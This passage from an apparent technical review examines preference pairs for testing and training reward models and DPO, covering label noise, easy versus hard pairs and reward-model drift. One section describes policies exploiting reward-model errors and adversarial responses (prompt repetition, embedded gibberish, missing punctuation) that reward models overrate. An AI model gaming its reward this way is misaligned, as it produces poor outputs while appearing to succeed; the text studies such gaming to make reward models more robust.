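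Chen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the reference model. Let $c$ be the log of how many times more likely the reference model is to write the rejected response than the chosen one. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma$ of the difference in implicit rewards. For the tuned model to rank the pair correctly, that difference must reach $\beta c$, so the loss must satisfy

$$\text{Loss} \;\le\; -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

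Training starts at a loss of 0.69. In the example above, $c$ is 20, so the loss has to fall to 0.13. If $c$ is 50, which is quite possible for long responses, the loss has to fall below 0.007. DPO's gradient has nearly vanished by then, and the model will usually have started to overfit on other pairs.

Experiments on three language models trained on HH-RLHF supported this account. When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model had originally ranked wrongly. Most of the progress had come from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

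Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean a better model. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's own responses. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the quality of its writing fell. The researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

The four models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. Later work has mostly tried to raise ranking accuracy. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that DPO devotes too much of its training to pairs the model already ranks correctly. Their method requires a wider margin on misranked pairs, and they report better ranking accuracy, instruction following and reasoning. The last two gains matter more, because higher ranking accuracy did not always mean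 better writing in the earlier study.

### How a reward model goes out of date

Developers often train a reward model on responses from the policy's starting version. A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences on every kind of response, so training makes it most accurate on the kinds it sees often. PPO then moves the policy toward other kinds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the reward model that best fits that policy's responses may not be the best one for the current policy's responses.

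New human labels for the current policy's responses would help, but they are expensive. Ackermann and his co-authors instead reuse the old pairs and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

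Importance weighting estimates the reward model's average loss on fresh pairs from the current policy by multiplying the loss on each existing pair by a weight, then averaging. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response as the model that originally wrote it, and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

Retraining the reward model after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers alternated between long stretches of PPO and retraining. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. With three such stages, the share of Pythia 1B's summaries that beat the reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it was 89.6%, compared with 80.5%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points.

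Importance weighting probably did not produce most of this gain. Each weight is the product of probability ratios over every token, so it can easily reach the millions or fall close to zero, and a few pairs would dominate training. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments. That turns a weight of one billion into 1.02, so the corrected loss must have been almost the same as the ordinary one.

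After each stage, the method also measures PPO's drift penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one. In a single-run comparison on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty 67.5%, and the full method 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new penalty accounts for about 8 of the 12 points gained by the three-stage method. Some of the rest may come from replacing the reward model, since a new one makes somewhat different errors from those the policy has learned to exploit.

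The principle worked in a toy problem with the full weights, where the corrected reward model let the policy keep improving after ordinary PPO had stalled. But reweighting requires the starting policy's probability for every training response, which developers rarely have for pairs from mixed sources. It also can't supply examples of anything the starting policy never generated. The prompts may change as well as the responses, and these weights don't account for that shift, though *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes it in its analysis.

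In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update a small part of the reward model after every training step and give it access to the policy's internal activations. Accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs was 72.3% for the original reward model, and 77.4% and 78.6% after training alongside two policies. These pairs are off-policy, so the gain doesn't show that the reward model got better at judging the policy's latest responses, but the policies improved. Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on a chatbot benchmark was 34.5% with the updated reward model and 28.4% with the fixed one.

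Researchers seldom measure a scorer on the responses the policy writes during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did so for 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote while learning mathematics. They used the answer key to check the probability a judge gave that each answer was correct. Their company's judge had a calibration error, roughly the typical gap between stated probability and actual success rate, of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 points for a standard judge built on the same language model.

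The company's judge showed no sign of getting worse over 100 training steps, so a scorer does not always go out of date quickly. It did worse in a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, where it gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A test on typical problems would not have shown this overestimate.

### Rewards for a familiar style

In on-policy pairs, the same model writes both responses, so authorship also can't reveal which one was rejected. Curci and colleagues showed that the habits of two models can reveal which one wrote a response. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models respond to such habits.

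They first needed a measure of how typical a response is of a particular language model $m$. They took the log-probability that $m$ gives the response, divided it by the response's length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname{median}_{k \ne m} \frac{\log P_k(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

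The subtraction matters because every model assigns high probability to plain, predictable text. A high value means the response is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. The researchers correlated this measure with the rewards that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses from a dataset covering 24 language models.

The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. If the two quantities are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 means that the response more typical of that model gets the higher reward in about 57% of random pairs, rising to about 64% at a correlation of 0.4.

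Some of this may be good judgement, since a response typical of a strong model may be better. The study doesn't separate style from quality. It also pools responses to different prompts, whereas in practice a scorer compares responses to the same prompt. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a set of pairs in which one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones.

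Taking both responses from one policy largely removes this problem, but Wen and colleagues' mixed results for PPO and best-of-N show that it doesn't guarantee a better test. One policy's responses still differ in length and formatting, so those shortcuts remain. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, which could inflate scores in use if a policy drifts toward that model's style.

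### Searching for responses that the reward model overrates

Pairs sampled from the current policy can miss flaws that only a later policy will exploit. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one response in 10,000. This will hardly change preference accuracy on random pairs, but an overrated response will appear among the samples for 0.16% of prompts with best-of-16 sampling and 12% with best-of-1,280. In PPO, sampling one such response is enough to start a feedback loop, because the high reward makes the policy more likely to write similar responses.

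Testers can look for these responses deliberately. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search method called Adv-RM, which trains a separate language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Disagreement this large usually means the response is unlike anything in the training data and the high score is a mistake.

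The researchers tried this on three of the best reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response higher than an ordinary one but the judges preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

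The responses were often obviously bad to a person, but they were hard negatives for the reward models. One reward model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Such responses can also be difficult for a judge model, as Llama's 24% shows, so an automatic labeler may miss some of them.

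Bukharin and his co-authors then added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model, and repeated the process once. Policies trained with the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one. But the reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer comparing the two reward models by average accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

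The whole process took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. It can miss responses that both reward models overrate. Adding many more adversarial examples made the policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another.

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide how responses are generated. Its method, REFORM, builds a response word by word, choosing among words that are likely under a policy and favoring one that moves the reward in the wrong direction. This produces good responses with low rewards and, when the policy was trained on reversed preferences, bad responses with high rewards. Responses are labeled good or bad mainly according to which policy produced them, so some labels may be wrong.

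The researchers made such variants for 5% of the training pairs and trained a new reward model on the enlarged dataset. On average, it lost less accuracy than the original model when they added padding, repetition or misspellings to the test responses, but it did slightly worse with capitalized words. On unaltered pairs, its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 63.3% for the original, on one dataset and 67.0%, compared with 68.8%, on another. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, those differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

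Both methods test robustness, meaning how easily someone can find a response that the reward model misjudges. They keep only responses that the reward model gets wrong, so its accuracy on them is zero by construction and doesn't estimate its average accuracy. Similarly, a retriever does badly on negatives it has mined itself. More useful measures are how often the search succeeds, how much computation it needs, and whether the errors it finds also appear when a policy is trained with the reward model.

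### What on-policy pairs cost

On-policy pairs, like reward models, go out of date as the policy changes. The responses in a set sampled before PPO come from the starting policy, so a developer who wants to keep the set current has to keep sampling and labelling. Automatic checks make this practical in mathematics and code, but most chatbot requests need a human or a judge model to label the responses.

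Taking rejected responses from the policy itself makes reward models hard to compare. If two laboratories each test a reward model on their own policy's responses, a difference in accuracy may come from the reward models, the policies or the labels. Testing both reward models on the same pairs solves this, but those pairs are off-policy for at least one laboratory.

Many on-policy pairs are also nearly tied. A strong policy may answer an easy question correctly sixteen times out of sixteen, leaving no wrong answer to use as the rejected response. Huang and colleagues report that a policy's responses grow more alike late in training, and that reward models often give them almost identical scores. Under the noise model, pairs with narrow gaps need many more comparisons and are mislabeled more often. A developer can keep only pairs with a clear difference in quality, but accuracy on those will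 overstate how well the scorer handles the rest.

### Matching the source to the use

On-policy pairs are the natural choice for best-of-N sampling. The sampling doesn't change the policy, so the developer can use one labelled set until they replace the policy.

For PPO, testing the reward model only on responses from the starting policy isn't enough. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a reward model that ranked those responses well still produced a worse policy than a less accurate reward model did. Developers should therefore test the reward model again on responses from several points in training, and search adversarially for errors that training hasn't yet exposed. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also recommends looking for responses with unusually high rewards and checking the policy with tests that don't involve the reward model.

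A judge that ranks chatbots from different companies compares text by different models, so pairs that mix models are the realistic test for it, as long as each model supplies both chosen and rejected responses. Otherwise the judge can score well by recognizing which model wrote each response.

Public benchmarks need fixed pairs so that every scorer is tested on the same data. Benchmark designers can still take both responses in each pair from one model, use many models across the benchmark, and publish which model wrote each response. A developer could then look up a scorer's accuracy on the models most like their own policy. These pairs cannot replace a direct test of a chatbot, which requires grading responses the chatbot writes itself.

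## Training on easy and hard pairs, and the reliability of their labels

Developers also train reward models and policies on preference pairs, and researchers have tested whether easy or hard pairs work better for this. These experiments matter for evaluation because a model can learn to judge quality from pairs only if their labels are usually right. If adding a certain kind of pair makes a model worse, wrong labels are a likely cause, and they would also make a test built from such pairs unreliable.

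But a pair that works well as a test can still be bad for training. Suppose two answers about Schrödinger's cat are identical except that one says "superposition" where the other says "entanglement". They make a good test, but a model trained on them with DPO may learn the wrong thing. DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which is known as likelihood displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* links this effect to pairs of very similar responses.

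The value of a training pair also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems whose final answers had to appear in a box. The share of answers with a box rose from 42% to 98%, so further practice at boxing answers would have taught the policy very little. But testing a checker that looks for boxes still requires answers without them. On the trained policy's own answers, even a perfect box checker could barely separate successes from failures (an AUROC of 52%, down from 92%), because nearly all the remaining failures were mathematical errors.

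### The case for easy pairs

In *REAL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) split HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, by how similar the two responses in each pair were. They turned each response into a vector to measure similarity, then called the more similar half of the pairs hard and the other half easy. They used DPO to train three small language models on each half, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses before and after DPO.

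Across the three models and two kinds of data, training on the easy half always gave a higher win rate than training on the hard half, by 2 to 6 points. Each win rate came from only 100 prompts, with a standard error of more than 4 points, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference. The hard half gave a higher win rate than a random half in three of the six cases and a lower one in the other three, so it was not clearly worse.

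The researchers suspected bad labels, so they had GPT-4 relabel 200 pairs from each group. Its labels differed from the originals more often when the responses were similar. The researchers concluded that wrong labels outweighed any benefit from training on the hard pairs.

The result was less clear-cut on their second dataset, which consists of Reddit questions with several answers each. The best pairs came from the centres of two clusters of answers and were neither the most nor the least similar. The model trained on the least similar pairs lost most often in GPT-4's comparisons.

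Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, selected pairs by reward. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to score the same pairs, and calculated each pair's preference difference:

$$\text{PD} = \lvert r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) \rvert$$

They then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest differences and used these models in PPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's response to the chosen response in the test set.

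| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The subset figures are the best results from several subset sizes, which inflates both columns in the same way. Selecting the pairs with the largest preference differences beat random selection by 6 to 9 points. When the researchers kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

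Preference accuracy would not have shown this improvement. On the test set, reward models trained on pairs with large differences were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets. They were only more confident, meaning that their score differences implied a higher probability of being right. The wider spread of scores, which Razin and colleagues found to matter, may have helped PPO, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

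*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also favors easy pairs. It ranks pairs by validation loss, which is high when a trained model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. Dropping the high-loss pairs improved DPO for four language models on two datasets. Presenting the remaining pairs from easy to hard instead of in random order made little difference, so the gain came from dropping the high-loss pairs.

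A wrong label also produces a high validation loss, so this measure mixes hard pairs with mislabelled ones. The gain was larger on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on a cleaner dataset. *Less is More* (2025) also selects pairs with large margins to reduce noise, and it combines several estimates of the margin because any one reward model can be wrong.

### The case for hard pairs

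Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, argue that a policy learns most from rejected responses that are nearly as good as the chosen one. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling, starts with 100 generated responses to each prompt and a reward model's score $r_i$ for each. During training, it draws a rejected response with probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\gamma r_j)}$$

Suppose three rejected responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2. With $\gamma = 5$, the method draws the best one 99% of the time, and with $\gamma = -5$ it draws the worst one 99% of the time. The method raises $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, so despite its name it starts with easy negatives and ends with hard ones. Its results therefore don't show that hard negatives alone would work.

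On HH-RLHF, the method raised the policy's average margin between chosen and rejected responses, measured by DPO's implicit reward, from 0.349 to 2.723. But a separate reward model scored the policy's own responses almost the same on average as those from ordinary DPO (0.430 and 0.431). On a safety dataset, the margin hardly changed and the score fell slightly. The larger margin on HH-RLHF shows that the policy ranks responses better, but this doesn't guarantee that it writes better ones.

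Other measures were more favorable to the new policy. On HH-RLHF, a judge model rated its responses better than ordinary DPO's in 59% of comparisons and worse in 14%, with ties in the rest. In a small study of 30 prompts, 20 people gave the new policy's responses an average of 3.93 out of 5 and ordinary DPO's 3.82.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) makes a more direct case for hard pairs. It reports better alignment on four datasets from training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap in DPO's implicit reward. Lin and colleagues found the reverse when they selected pairs by implicit reward. Training on the 60% of HH-RLHF pairs with the largest gaps gave a win rate of 73.6%, compared with 66.8% for all the pairs. The two studies used different datasets, so differences in label quality are one possible explanation.

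Another approach is to choose prompts for which a reward model's preferences vary widely across pairs of responses. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a win rate of 37.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, after training on the top 10% of prompts by this measure. Training on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%. The half-point difference is well within sampling error for a benchmark of 805 questions, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the prompts is still useful. The method also beat selection by reward gap, especially when the reward model was small and less reliable.

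### Separating difficulty from wrong labels

These studies vary the labels, the data and the definition of difficulty at once. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026). They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and defined a hard pair as one whose two responses have a small gap between their oracle scores.

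Easy pairs consistently gave better results for reward models, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest for small models and persisted with noise added to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of the data often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better. Since the oracle defines which response is better, wrong labels can't be the only reason that models learn less from hard pairs.

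But the result applies only to one meaning of "hard".

| Study | A pair is hard if | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Its responses have similar vectors | Easy pairs, in most tests |
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model gives close scores | Easy pairs |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Its validation loss is high | Easy pairs |
| Zou and colleagues | The rejected response has a high reward | Moving from easy to hard |
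| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | DPO's implicit rewards are close | Hard pairs |
| Wibisono and colleagues | An oracle gives close scores | Easy pairs |

The entanglement pair is hard by the first definition because the answers are near-copies, but easy by the last because an oracle that valued correct physics would give them very different scores. Wibisono and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against training on pairs with nearly equal oracle scores, but not against training on pairs where one answer has a large, well-hidden error.

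### Small-margin pairs as examples to imitate

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* proposes keeping the hard pairs but using them differently. It first divides UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then trains a policy with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Policies were worse when the gap was narrower.

They then ran DPO on the easier pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and finished with supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 hardest. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen response and doesn't use the rejected one. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, from 20.4% to 16.6%.

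The method was also sensitive to the cut-off. It had used fine-tuning for pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 6.5%, and a cut-off of 1.5 lowered it to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

The gain on AlpacaEval shows that the chosen response in a narrow-gap pair can be worth imitating, but not that the label is right, because two good responses can both be worth imitating whichever one the label favors. A test uses only the comparison between the two responses, and this method discards that comparison for its hardest pairs.

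The same researchers tested the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which drops hard pairs. With Llama 3 8B, it raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-adjusted rate fell slightly, from 9.4% to 8.9%. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama, the length-adjusted rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A gap that large may come from unsuitable training settings rather than the choice of pairs.

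### Sorting code errors by how many judges they fool

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, measured difficulty by how often a wrong answer fools judge models. Their task is to fill a gap in a program, and the right completion is the original developer's code. Three strong language models wrote wrong completions, such as code that calls a method that doesn't exist.

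Three other models then judged each wrong completion without being told that it was meant to be wrong. The fool rate is the share of these models that accepted the completion. The researchers divided the examples into easy, medium and hard groups by fool rate and trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 5,000 from each, with the same mix of programming languages and error types. They tested the resulting models on 1,950 gaps, counting only exact matches with the right code.

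| Training examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% |
| Medium | 37.4% |
| Hard | 37.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement was between the easy and medium groups. With about 16,600 examples in each group, the three results were within a point of one another, so difficulty mattered only when data were scarce.

Even the small experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers trained only on the right completions and used the wrong ones just to sort the examples. Places in a program where a convincing mistake is possible may make better exercises, but the model never learned from the mistakes. All three trained models also did worse than the original model, which scored 42.8%. In another experiment, a random 5,000 examples gave only 18.7%, so something other than difficulty can have a much larger effect.

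With 100,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning raised the score to 61.7%. The researchers also trained on the full pairs, including the wrong completions. DPO lowered the score to 24.2%, while ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen response with a preference term, raised it to 62.4%. Both methods used the same pairs, so a bad result with one doesn't show that the pairs are bad.

The hardest group would need more checking before use as a test. Nobody ran the programs, so some completions that fooled every judge may have been correct. Such errors do no harm when the model imitates only the developer's code, but on a test, a scorer would lose points for recognizing that the other completion also works.

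### On-policy pairs and the stage of training

The best source of pairs can change as a policy improves. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO, using on-policy or off-policy pairs in each round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of pairs, so different labelling standards can't explain the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

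| Model | Start | One round, off-policy | One round, on-policy | Off-policy, then on-policy | On-policy twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 40.6% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 33.3% | about 19% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.6% |

In the first round, on-policy pairs helped Llama three times as much as off-policy pairs did, but they helped Zephyr less than half as much. After one off-policy round, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy pairs and 3 from more off-policy pairs. The researchers propose that a policy first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine what it has learned. Phi-2 barely changed in any condition, so its results add little evidence for or against this explanation.

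Responses also differed in their value for training and for testing in Zephyr's first round. Zephyr's own responses were poor training data at that point, but they were still the right ones for testing a reward model that would have to rank them.

### Wrong labels in HH-RLHF

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that 30 to 40% of the pairs in human-labelled datasets are mislabelled or ambiguous. If even 20% of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect scorer would get only 80% under the label-error formula given earlier.

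Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to clean HH-RLHF in *Elephant in the Room*. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair four times without seeing the original label. If at least three verdicts agreed, they treated the pair as reliable, even when GPT-4 had reversed the original preference. They removed pairs with a two–two split as too vague, along with pairs that had identical or empty responses or a toxic chosen response.

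Four verdicts are too few to catch most ties. If GPT-4 chose at random on tied pairs, its verdicts would split two–two only 37.5% of the time. The other 62.5% of tied pairs would be kept with arbitrary labels. With twelve verdicts and the same three-quarters threshold, only about 15% would be kept.

Lin and colleagues collected twelve verdicts from GPT-4 on each of 512 HH-RLHF pairs. In the fifth of pairs with the largest difference in reward, the verdicts were unanimous for more than half of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest difference, the verdicts were unanimous for fewer than 40% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time. A small difference in reward is therefore a good warning sign of an unreliable label in this dataset.

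But repeated verdicts can't correct a consistent bias. One of the judges that Usami and colleagues tested often chose the same one of two equally good answers whichever came first. Repeating the comparisons would probably have made those arbitrary preferences look like reliable labels. Similarly, the cleaned HH-RLHF labels record GPT-4's preferences, so a scorer with similar preferences will have an advantage.

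Cleaning the labels also doesn't guarantee that two benchmarks will agree. The reward model Beaver 7B scored 87.4% on RewardBench's Chat pairs but only 25.4% on one set of cleaned helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. A score so far below chance suggests that the model consistently prefers something GPT-4 doesn't.

### Hard pairs or ambiguous pairs

The relabelling results support a general objection to hard benchmarks. If many "hard" pairs contain two equally good responses, scorers fail on them because the labels are arbitrary, and making a benchmark harder mostly adds noise. The problem is serious for pairs selected only because their scores are close or models often get them wrong.

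Labels are mostly reliable when a program can check the answers. In that setting, training on hard problems sometimes works best. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* compared easy, medium, hard and random problems for GRPO and found the largest gains, up to 47%, from the hardest ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) instead found that medium problems worked best. They raised average scores for three models by 0.5 to 1 point compared with training on all the problems, while hard problems lowered them by 1.1 to 11.2 points.

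The disagreement may depend on how many of the hard problems the model can ever solve. GRPO trains a model on the differences between its answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer is wrong. This limit doesn't apply to testing, because a tester can pair one of the model's wrong answers with a correct solution from another source to get a hard pair with a reliable label.

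Agreement among people can distinguish hard pairs from ambiguous ones when questions have no checkable answers. Experts nearly always agreed on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so these pairs are hard for models but not ambiguous. If the experts had often disagreed, the models' errors would have been much weaker evidence of poor judgment.

Adding annotators makes labels more reliable only slowly when the quality gap is narrow. In the earlier noise model, a rater with the same noise as the better scorer is right 63.8% of the time at a gap of 0.5. If raters' errors are independent, a majority of five such raters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 90%. Estimating the share of people who prefer each response takes even more annotations. Lin and colleagues calculate that an estimate within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotations for an unclear pair, depending on the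 confidence required.

Testers can also let annotators declare ties, then leave the tied pairs out of the accuracy figure and use them to check whether a scorer strongly prefers one response for no good reason. RewardBench 2's Ties domain does a similar check with several correct answers. But the number of ties depends heavily on the instructions, as Usami and colleagues found with their stricter prompt, so accuracy on the remaining pairs is hard to interpret unless testers also publish the instructions and the share of ties.
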